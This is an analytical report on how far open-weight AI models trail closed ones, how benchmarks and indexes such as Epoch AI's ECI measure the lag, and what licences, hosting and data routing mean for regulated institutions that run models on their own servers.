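# The capability gap between open and closed AI models, and what it means for on-premise use in regulated institutions

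## Open-weight models, closed models and on-premise deployment

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. A closed model's parameters stay with the developer or its partners, and everyone else uses the model as a service over a network. The strongest models are closed, but hospitals, banks, law firms and public bodies hold data that they are often not allowed to send to an outside company, or would rather not. They can instead run an open-weight model on hardware they control, inside their own network, which is called on-premise deployment. How much capability they give up by doing so depends on the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimates in its running collection *Open-weight models* that this gap averaged about four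 months of progress in the first part of 2026.

### From prompt to answer

The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small, connected calculating units. The strength of each connection is a number called a parameter, or weight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second International AI Safety Report that a training algorithm runs the model on enormous numbers of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights are not entered by hand, and nobody can read a fact off any single one. When training stops, the weights stop changing, and they contain whatever the model has learned.

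A model is stored as a set of files. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a leading Chinese open-weight model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. The files for its predecessor, Kimi K3, totaled 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the site where developers publish most open-weight models (Willison, 2026).

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through the model's layers, where the processor repeatedly multiplies them by the model's parameters. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. A 300-word reply takes about 400 rounds. Reasoning models, which write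 out intermediate steps before they answer, take many more.

A model can process a prompt only if the prompt and the model's parameters are on the same machines. An institution must therefore either send its text to the machines that host the parameters or copy the parameters onto its own machines.

When an institution uses a closed model, its prompts go to the provider's servers. An employee types into a web page, or the institution's software sends the prompt through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls another. The prompt crosses the internet in encrypted form, and the provider's servers decrypt it, run the model and send back the answer. The provider usually runs other software alongside the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing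 and web access. A provider may also filter prompts and answers for misuse, or keep copies of both for a time. The contract governs how long it keeps them, who may look at them and in which country the servers are located. The institution can negotiate these terms, but it can't inspect the servers to check that the provider follows them.

An institution can download an open-weight model's files once and load them onto its own processors. Moonshot AI gives the commands for doing this with vLLM, a free program that serves models to users. Its example then sends a test prompt to "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself. The request has the same format as one to OpenAI's service, so software written for a closed model may need little more than a new address.

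A model performs the same computation on an institution's own servers as on a developer's, but the responsibilities differ. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for all its customers at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot guarantee that anyone installs the fix. However, an open-weight model that a hospital runs itself stays the same after testing unless the hospital changes it. The hospital may want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data. Bengio and colleagues mention medical note-taking and legal drafting as uses for this. The download contains only the model, so the institution has to supply the filters, user accounts, document search and logs itself.

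In *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, Gupta describes the result as a model that runs without sending anything outside. That is true of the model alone, but if staff connect it to a web search tool, the tool sends the search terms outside.

### Where the model can run

Between a public website and a sealed room there is a range of arrangements. Four of them cover most cases:

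- Public service: staff or software use the provider's ordinary website or API, on machines that serve many customers.
- Dedicated cloud: a cloud company runs the model in an account or on capacity reserved for the institution, with contract terms on location, storage and access.
- On-premise: the model runs on hardware the institution controls, inside its own network. With few exceptions this takes an open-weight model.
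- Air-gapped: the on-premise system has no network connection to the outside at all, and staff bring in new models and updates on physical media.

It is easy to assume that choosing an open-weight model settles where the data goes. It doesn't. Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026, is a good case, because a customer can either download it or rent it through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, Amazon's cloud division states that Bedrock neither stores the data nor trains on it. But in European regions such as Frankfurt and Zurich, Bedrock offers Ergo only with global routing, so a request from a German clinic may end up in a data centre on another continent. The same clinic running the same files in its own basement would have no such problem. (It would have others,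 starting with the price of the hardware.)

### What makes a setting regulated

In this report, an institution is regulated if an outside body that can impose penalties sets conditions on how it works and handles data, and the institution must be able to show that it met them.

A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters has to give it the patient's record, including diagnoses, medication and perhaps a note about alcohol or a psychiatric admission. Doctors owe the patient confidentiality, and health privacy law usually extends that duty to any company that handles the record for them. If a letter leaves out an allergy, someone has to find out why.

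A bank might want summaries of loan applications for its credit officers. Its data is less intimate than the hospital's, though its customers may disagree. Unlike the hospital, the bank has a supervisor that can ask how it reached its lending decisions, which outside suppliers it depends on, and how it would keep operating if one of them failed.

The third case is a tax office that wants to sort and answer letters. Taxpayers can't switch to a different tax office, and they must give it their information. The office must keep that information secret, and when it decides against a taxpayer, it must generally give reasons that a court can review.

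Rules of this kind seldom require an institution to run its own servers. They hold it responsible for what happens to its data wherever the data goes, and some institutions decide that the simplest way to comply is to keep the data on their own systems. Gupta cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 42% of businesses had open-weight models in production, mostly for routine work and sensitive work. The survey covered businesses in general, so it gives little indication of how many hospitals or tax offices have done the same.

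### Open weights, open source and licences

Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code, the human-readable text that programmers edit to change the program. A model's parameters are a poor equivalent because they are produced by training and reveal little about how it went.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate one for AI. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release the parameters, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and information about the training data, all on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. Developers must also share the data itself where the law allows. Where it doesn't, as with patient records, a detailed description is enough, which a hospital could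 use to build a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. Critics argue that releasing anything less than all the data defeats the purpose, because outsiders can't fully reproduce or inspect the model. The Initiative replies that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of medicine in particular.

Most developers do not meet even the more lenient rule. In the Initiative's trials, research models such as Pythia and OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data information the definition requires. Fully open models exist, including one Mozilla describes that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with weights, data and training code. But an institution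 that runs one of the better-known models on its own premises will generally not be able to find out what it was trained on, even though it controls the data it gives the model.

Open weights come with a licence, which is a contract. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) divides these licences into permissive and custom. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. DeepSeek's models use MIT, while Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0. Custom licences add conditions, and Lambert notes that many of these have never been tested in court.

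Most of the conditions target companies that sell access to models, but some could also apply to regulated institutions. Under the licence for Kimi K3, a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use if it or an affiliate runs a model-hosting business and the group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. This would not affect a hospital, but it might affect a bank whose parent group also sells cloud services. The licence also requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to show the name "Kimi K3" on its interface. A large bank's app could plausibly meet the revenue threshold, though Lambert remarks that such branding rules have mostly never stuck.

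Amazon's terms for Ergo affect regulated work more directly. KIberblick reports that Amazon has not designed or tested Ergo for uses that count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, such as selecting job applicants, and that anyone who builds a system for such a use bears the risk alone. For consequential decisions in credit, medicine, employment or law, Amazon requires human oversight, testing and notices to the people who use the system. The licence also forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards, but altered copies without them were on Hugging Face within a day of the release. An institution that obtains one of those copies breaches the licence, regardless of how it uses the copy.

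Licence terms also change between versions, so a legal department that approved "Kimi" or "Gemma" a year ago has not necessarily approved the terms of the current version. According to Willison, Moonshot's K2 licence of July 2025 was the MIT licence plus the display rule; K3 added the requirement for a separate agreement. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under MIT, but the licence for its successor, GLM-5.3, requires a security review of companies above a $10 billion threshold, which the largest banks exceed. Google has loosened its terms. Those for the first three generations of Gemma let it restrict use remotely, but it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 instead.

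### The leading models in December 2026

Three American companies make the leading closed models: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra and Google with Gemini 4. Some comparisons, including Amazon's, still use the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Open-weight models come from more developers, most of them Chinese. Moonshot AI makes Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, Z.ai makes GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek makes the V4 series. Outside China, the French company Mistral makes Mistral Large 4 and Amazon makes Ergo. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* to rank Claude Fable 5.2 first among closed models, K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and Ergo first among American open-weight models.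 The developer's nationality matters because some institutions will not run a Chinese model even on their own hardware. KIberblick names these institutions among the likely customers for Ergo.

Any such list goes stale quickly. By late October, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, was already comparing K3.1 Pro with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi. Launch dates can also mislead an institution that runs its own servers, because it can't run a model on them until the weights are released. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October but released the weights on 4 November. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time because of the model's skill at finding security holes, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

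A given hospital also may not be able to use the best open-weight model. The smallest official version of Ergo needs a server full of current data-centre processors, and K3.1 Pro has more than twice as many parameters. Most open-weight models are far smaller. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) gives the range as under one billion to nearly three trillion parameters, and Z.ai itself offers GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion, under the MIT licence.

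How much the difference matters depends heavily on the work. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 86.2 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional office work, against 84.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Amazon was measuring its own product, but it had little reason to invent scores that favor a rival so heavily. A tax office sorting letters and a bank rebuilding its payment software could reasonably choose different models from these two. Each needs to know whether the best model it is allowed and able to run locally is good enough for its task.

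## How the gap is measured

There are two common ways to measure the gap between open and closed models. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same date. The capability lag is the number of months since closed models first reached the best open-weight model's current level. People usually quote the lag. For a hospital considering running its own model, the lag is roughly the age of the closed model it would in effect be using.

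The score gap or the lag can change while the other stays the same. If nobody releases a model for a month, the score gap stays the same and the lag grows by a month. If all developers speed up and the open ones stay four months behind, the lag stays the same but the score gap widens, because developers now make more progress in four months. A lag of four months means that today's open models match closed models from four months ago. Neither measure is a forecast, so an open model may take more or less than four months to match today's best closed model.

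### From many tests to one score

Both measures need a score that puts every model on one scale, and no single test provides it. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that most of them saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. Testers then move on to harder tests and may never run the older models on them, so a model from 2024 and one from 2026 can have few tests in common.

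Psychologists who design tests for people face a similar problem when students sit different exams. Their solution is item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, applies the theory to AI models. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

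p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. CAISI then plots the abilities on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

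Measuring the gap in odds matters near the top of a test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. The gap is only 4.1 percentage points, but GPT-5.5 got about half as many questions wrong, and its odds of a right answer were twice as high.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Epoch AI takes its data partly from leaderboards that other organizations run, such as Humanity's Last Exam and GDPval, and for some older tests it uses scores that the developers reported themselves. It rescales results from multiple-choice and other tests where guessing would earn marks, so that guessing alone earns zero.

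Only the differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch AI designed the scale so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" that the research organization METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

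Any index of this kind combines a model's abilities into one score. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor with long documents gets a score in between, which is of little use to a law firm that only needs a model to read documents.

### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

Epoch AI published its estimate on 29 May 2026 and based it on every day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day it took three steps:

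1. It picked the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those available by that date.
2. It looked back through the record of leading models and found the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
3. It counted the days since that date.

The average was four months.

ECI scores are estimates, and a different selection of test results would give slightly different ones. To judge whether one model scored significantly higher than another, Epoch AI used bootstrap resampling. It drew benchmark scores at random from its pool, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appeared in the new pool several times and others not at all. It then recalculated the whole index from the new pool, and repeated the process many times to get a range of plausible scores for each model. If the open-weight model beat the older closed model in at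 least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up.

It compared the two models within each resample, which is more informative than checking whether their ranges overlap. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has a range of 148.4 to 159.3, and GPT-5.5 Pro has a range of 155.8 to 167.5. This overlap doesn't make the models hard to tell apart. The ranges of nearly all recent models extend much further up than down, which suggests that some resamples raise all the models' scores together and leave their order mostly unchanged.

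The 5% rule favors open models because an open-weight model can score below an older closed model in 95 of 100 resamples and still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's point estimate, its best-guess score, to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months. The score gap is calculated by subtraction, without such a rule. It averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, which Epoch AI compares to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

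Six months is the better estimate for a hospital that wants to know the age of the closed model an open one would match. Four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data. The pace of frontier progress also supports the longer figure. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap corresponds to almost seven months.

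### A worked example

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. These are its score and those of some closed models in Epoch AI's table:

| Release date | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.2 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 153.7 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |

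Kimi K2.6 has an ECI score of 151.6, above GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro and below Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model with an ECI score to pass that level. Two closed models from the summer of 2025, xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, could conceivably have passed it earlier, but they have no score. By point estimates, the closed frontier was last at or below Kimi's level on 17 November 2025, 154 days, or five months, before Kimi's release. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi and scored just under 8 points higher.

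The 5% rule can shorten this lag. Gemini 3 Pro is less than two points ahead of Kimi K2.6, so it may well count as matched. If it does and GPT-5.2 does not, the lag on Kimi's release day falls to 131 days. The passage of time lengthens it again. No open-weight model with a higher ECI score appeared by 28 May, and by then the lag by point estimates had grown to 192 days. (DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April, but it had no ECI score either.)

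Tiny differences in score can also change the lag by months. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.22, and OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025, scored 148.13. By point estimates, Kimi K2.5 was 174 days behind on its release day. If it had scored 0.1 points lower, it would have been 232 days behind. This is a good reason to allow some tolerance, even if 5% is a lot, and to average the lag over many days instead of quoting it for a single day.

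### Public and private benchmarks

Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer can train on similar tasks to raise the model's score. A private benchmark makes both harder because its questions are not published. Epoch AI acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so its estimate of the gap may be too low.

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the gap on each test separately instead of merging the tests into an index. For each score threshold, usually set every five percentage points, it measured the time between the first closed model to cross it and the first open model to do so. For example, DeepSeek-R1 reached several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier. The recent lag was about 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and about 8 to 10 months on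 the eight private ones.

Some of that difference may come from how the tests are run. People who run private tests often send their questions to an outside company that hosts the open model, to keep the questions from the model's developer. Hosted copies sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. Closed developers have also had some access to a few of the private tests. Both problems would make the lag on private tests look too long, so that figure is probably somewhat too high, though they are unlikely to explain all of a four-month difference.

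CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 seem to fit the same pattern. PortBench, CAISI's private benchmark, requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. SWE-Bench Verified is a public collection of real software bugs for a model to fix.

| Benchmark | Access | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
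| SWE-Bench Verified | public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 nearly ties with Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond but is far behind on PortBench. Training towards public tests could explain this, but so could differences in subject and difficulty between the two benchmarks. GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test are also so close to saturation that they can hardly separate strong models. SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, is a fairer comparison with PortBench, which is private, since both test programming. Opus 4.8's odds of success are about 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both tests, so the gap between these two models is no wider on the private test. GPT-5.5's odds, however, are 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on the public test and five times on the private one. GLM-5.2's public score may be inflated, or GPT-5.5 may just be unusually good at PortBench.

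Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker on its private software benchmark than Opus 4.6, which is older than both. An institution that relied on Z.ai's announcement would have overestimated the model's coding ability.

Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In an earlier evaluation, summarized in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026. Both estimates are longer than Epoch AI's four months, but they describe particular models, draw on different tests and don't use the 5% rule.

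The least favorable result for open models comes from WeirdML, a benchmark of deliberately unusual machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported in 2025 that open models had not matched OpenAI's first reasoning models 11 months after their release. On ECI, by contrast, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B had passed o1 by July 2025.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, lists WeirdML among a few tests on which open models are very far behind, but says they do unexpectedly well on countless others. Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones, but considers it naive to explain their results by that alone. Lambert's argument about tasks that benchmarks barely cover is more worrying for regulated institutions. Closed developers are starting to train models for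 specialized work in accounting, law and healthcare, where data is more private than code. Lambert expects open models to struggle to keep up there, but admits that the evidence is very limited.

Benchmarks also go out of date, and statistics can't fully correct for this. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era and that measuring all historical models with one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake. An index like ECI can link old tests to new ones through the models tested on both. But a score based on chat and school mathematics in 2023 and on long programming tasks in 2026 doesn't measure quite the same thing in both years.

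### Unreleased models and unequal conditions

Developers usually have a new model for some time before they release it, and they may never release their best one. Raschka points out that closed developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and Epoch AI lists this as a second reason why its estimate may be too low. The objection is sound if the question is which developers are technically ahead. It matters much less to a bank choosing a model, because the right comparison is with closed models the bank could buy.

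Test conditions affect everyone's figures. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers in a quantized version, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that neither quantization nor a configuration error had made the model noticeably worse. For the capability tests of the closed models, it used versions without the outer layer of misuse filters that ordinary customers' versions have, so that refusals would not lower the scores.

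Even so, seemingly minor choices affected the scores. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specified how the model should lay out its answer. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI also reports that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and the number of tokens it allows. This is a reason to compare models using one evaluator's results rather than results from different evaluators.

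CAISI ran the downloaded files itself, so its setup is closer to on-premise deployment than most test setups are. But it used recent data-centre processors and allowed the maximum amount of reasoning. A hospital with older hardware, or many staff sharing one server, may have to give the model less time to reason, and would then get worse results from the same files.

### Reliability over long tasks

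A benchmark of short questions can hide differences that matter in long tasks. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another 98%. On a test of single steps, they would be practically tied. In a 100-step task where any mistake spoils the result and mistakes are independent, the first model would succeed 37% of the time and the second 13%.

METR's time horizon captures part of the gap. Mozilla used METR's data to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months in September 2026, and calculated that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. Epoch AI's gap of 8 ECI points implies a factor of about three, using the rough rule that the time horizon doubles with every five points. The two figures are approximate and cover different months, so they show only that closed models can handle substantially longer tasks.

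Mozilla concludes that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks under eight hours. This is too optimistic for regulated work, because the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. A tax office could not send out letters if half of them were wrong. It would need to know the task length at which the model succeeds 95 or 99% of the time. That length is much shorter, and the gap between open and closed models may be different at those success rates.

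Open models have a related weakness with long documents. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several pieces of information in a million-token text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Lambert notices the same lack of robustness in everyday use, where open models working as agents have to be restarted more often. An overall index doesn't show these weaknesses, but either could prevent a model from summarizing a patient's complete record.

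### Estimates since May 2026

Most newer estimates of the gap in general capability are under six months. Mozilla found a gap of five ECI points on 1 September, down from the average of eight that Epoch AI measured in the spring. At 14 points a year, five points equal a little over four months.

The most recent estimate is from 3 December. Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which the company's *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate across its own evaluations. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, scored 337, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had first reached Kimi's level 93 days before 3 December. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed after the release. Raschka required a closed model to at least match the open model's score, with no statistical tolerance,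 so the estimate is better compared with Epoch AI's six-month figure than with its four-month one. However, the two indexes combine different tests, which may explain some of the difference.

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, found that the lag between open and closed models, averaged over 18 benchmarks, had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On another Artificial Analysis index, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin extended that trend in a straight line, which reached zero on 3 December 2026, but did not believe the result.

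Tests of particular skills still show longer lags than the general indexes. Epoch AI found in September that open-weight models were about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs, a test of visual and spatial reasoning. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October.

All of these estimates use the best open-weight model available, whoever made it. An institution that won't run a Chinese model needs a different figure. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

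## How the gap has moved since 2023, and why

The gap between open and closed models has widened and narrowed several times since 2023. Typically a closed developer finds a way to give models a new kind of ability, and for some months no institution can download a comparable model. Other developers then work out the method, train their own models and publish the weights, but by then the closed developers have usually made further advances.

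### Three rounds of catching up

Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide this history into three periods and measure each with benchmarks from its own time. For each benchmark, they set the best result of the period to 100 and express the other results relative to it, then average across benchmarks. Scores from different periods are therefore not comparable.

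In the first period, from 2022 to 2024, the benchmarks tested school mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice questions and short programs. Meta's Llama-2-70B, released in July 2023, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. No open model closed that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, almost 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. DeepSeek V3 then nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. This was easier because the frontier had hardly moved, since OpenAI had built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter.

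In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and the gap opened again. DeepSeek R1 was 12.1 points behind o1-preview in January 2025. An updated R1 closed the gap in May, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out.

The third period is about agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. It began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed that model 4.8 months later with a score of 56.3. If these benchmarks are a fair guide, a bank that wanted a model as capable as Opus 4.5 on its own servers had to wait about five months.

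The catch-up times of 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months roughly halve from each period to the next, but there are only three of them, and the last depends on which closed model is the starting point. Cloutier and colleagues start from Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent. GPT-5.2 did better on the same benchmarks, and the first open model to pass it, GLM-5.2, came six months after it. With that figure, the times still fall but no longer halve.

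Closed developers have also sped up. In the first period they released a leading model every 213 days on average, in the second every 120 days and in the third every 51 days. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. Open developers now match any given closed model much sooner, but the closed developers are at least as many releases ahead when it happens. (Each release may be a smaller step than it used to be.)

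*Open and Closed* (2026), by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, measures how long open models took to match closed ones on individual benchmarks. Open models took 18 months to match GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 13 months on tests of programming and mathematics. They took at most seven months to match GPT-4o, and three to match Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond. RedMonk concludes that open models are catching up faster. That conclusion calls for caution, because GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and was not much more capable, so open developers had already closed most of the gap by the time it was released. Most of the scores also come from the models' own developers.

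### DeepSeek R1

R1 changed who makes open models more than it changed the size of the gap. Raschka puts it 130 days behind the closed frontier at release, an unremarkable lag. It surprised people because a little-known Chinese company had reproduced OpenAI's newest idea in four months, apparently at a fraction of the cost, and had published the weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. It also warns that many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

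Share prices fell sharply and soon recovered. R1 was less useful in practice than the reaction suggested. Cloutier and colleagues write that no one used it for economically valuable work.

Several other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek's example and began to release weights. Among them was Baidu, which cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases, two of the eight models from 2023 and 2024 are Chinese, compared with nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

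Meta had led the field until April 2025, when it released Llama 4 to general disappointment. The Maverick version of Llama 4 scored 133.5 on the ECI, lower than a DeepSeek V3 update from the month before, which scored 136.2. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted that it had used specialized, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores.

### Why the histories disagree

Epoch AI's estimates of the lag have changed over time. In 2024 it put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using its new ECI, it found an average lag of three months since January 2023 and a score gap of about 7 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the four-month lag in early 2026 as a slight widening. The apparent drop from 22 months to three mostly reflects the change from single benchmarks to an index with a statistical tolerance, but the three-month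 and four-month figures are comparable.

Lags computed from Artificial Analysis scores give a different history. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) used the company's Intelligence Index and found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3, then shrank to between two and three and a half months. The 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks instead found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, only a month after V3, and has since grown on both public and private tests.

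The choice of index explains much of this. The table gives the time between each open model and the first closed model that scored at least as high. The figures for Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index and the ECI come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). Those on the Progress Index come from Raschka. The two older ECI figures are based on scores Epoch AI published in October 2025.

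| Open-weight model | AA Intelligence Index | AA Progress Index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | – | 2.3 months | 2.3 months |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 9.8 months | – | 3.5 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2 months | 3.1 months | 4.4 months |

On the Intelligence Index, the lag fell steeply between DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K3. On the ECI it rose.

The Intelligence Index probably exaggerates the change at both ends. yaroslavvb applied its current version, which consists of hard recent tests, to every model, including old ones. Models from 2024 get so few answers right on these tests that a few lucky ones can change their order. As a result, V3 counts as no better than Claude 3 Opus, although it is more than five points ahead on the ECI. For recent models, scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the index. These are easy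 to see and train for, so a developer trying to catch up can raise its score on them quickly.

The ECI column is also open to question, because scaling01's score for Kimi K3 was preliminary. But Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind on the same measure, so the most plausible reading is that the gap widened modestly between 2024 and early 2026. Mozilla and Raschka found smaller gaps in the autumn, which suggests that the widening has since partly reversed.

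Chinese models alone have a longer average lag than open models as a whole, partly because Meta made the best open models of 2023 and early 2024. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

### How open developers keep up

The leading closed developers have far more computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The capability gap is surprisingly small given this difference. Lambert (2026) expected a wider one, and suggests in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the reason may be how performance depends on computing power.

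The relationship is roughly logarithmic, which means that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same number of points. A developer with a tenth of the leader's resources therefore stays a fixed number of points behind, however large both budgets become. Its lag is the time the leader needs to grow by that factor:

lag = ln(R) / ln(g)

Here R is the leader's advantage and g is the factor by which the leader's effective computing power, from hardware and better methods together, grows each year. If g is 10, a developer with a tenfold disadvantage is a year behind, while a five-month lag corresponds to a disadvantage of only 2.6 times. To lag by only five months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's resources would have to make up a factor of almost four in some other way.

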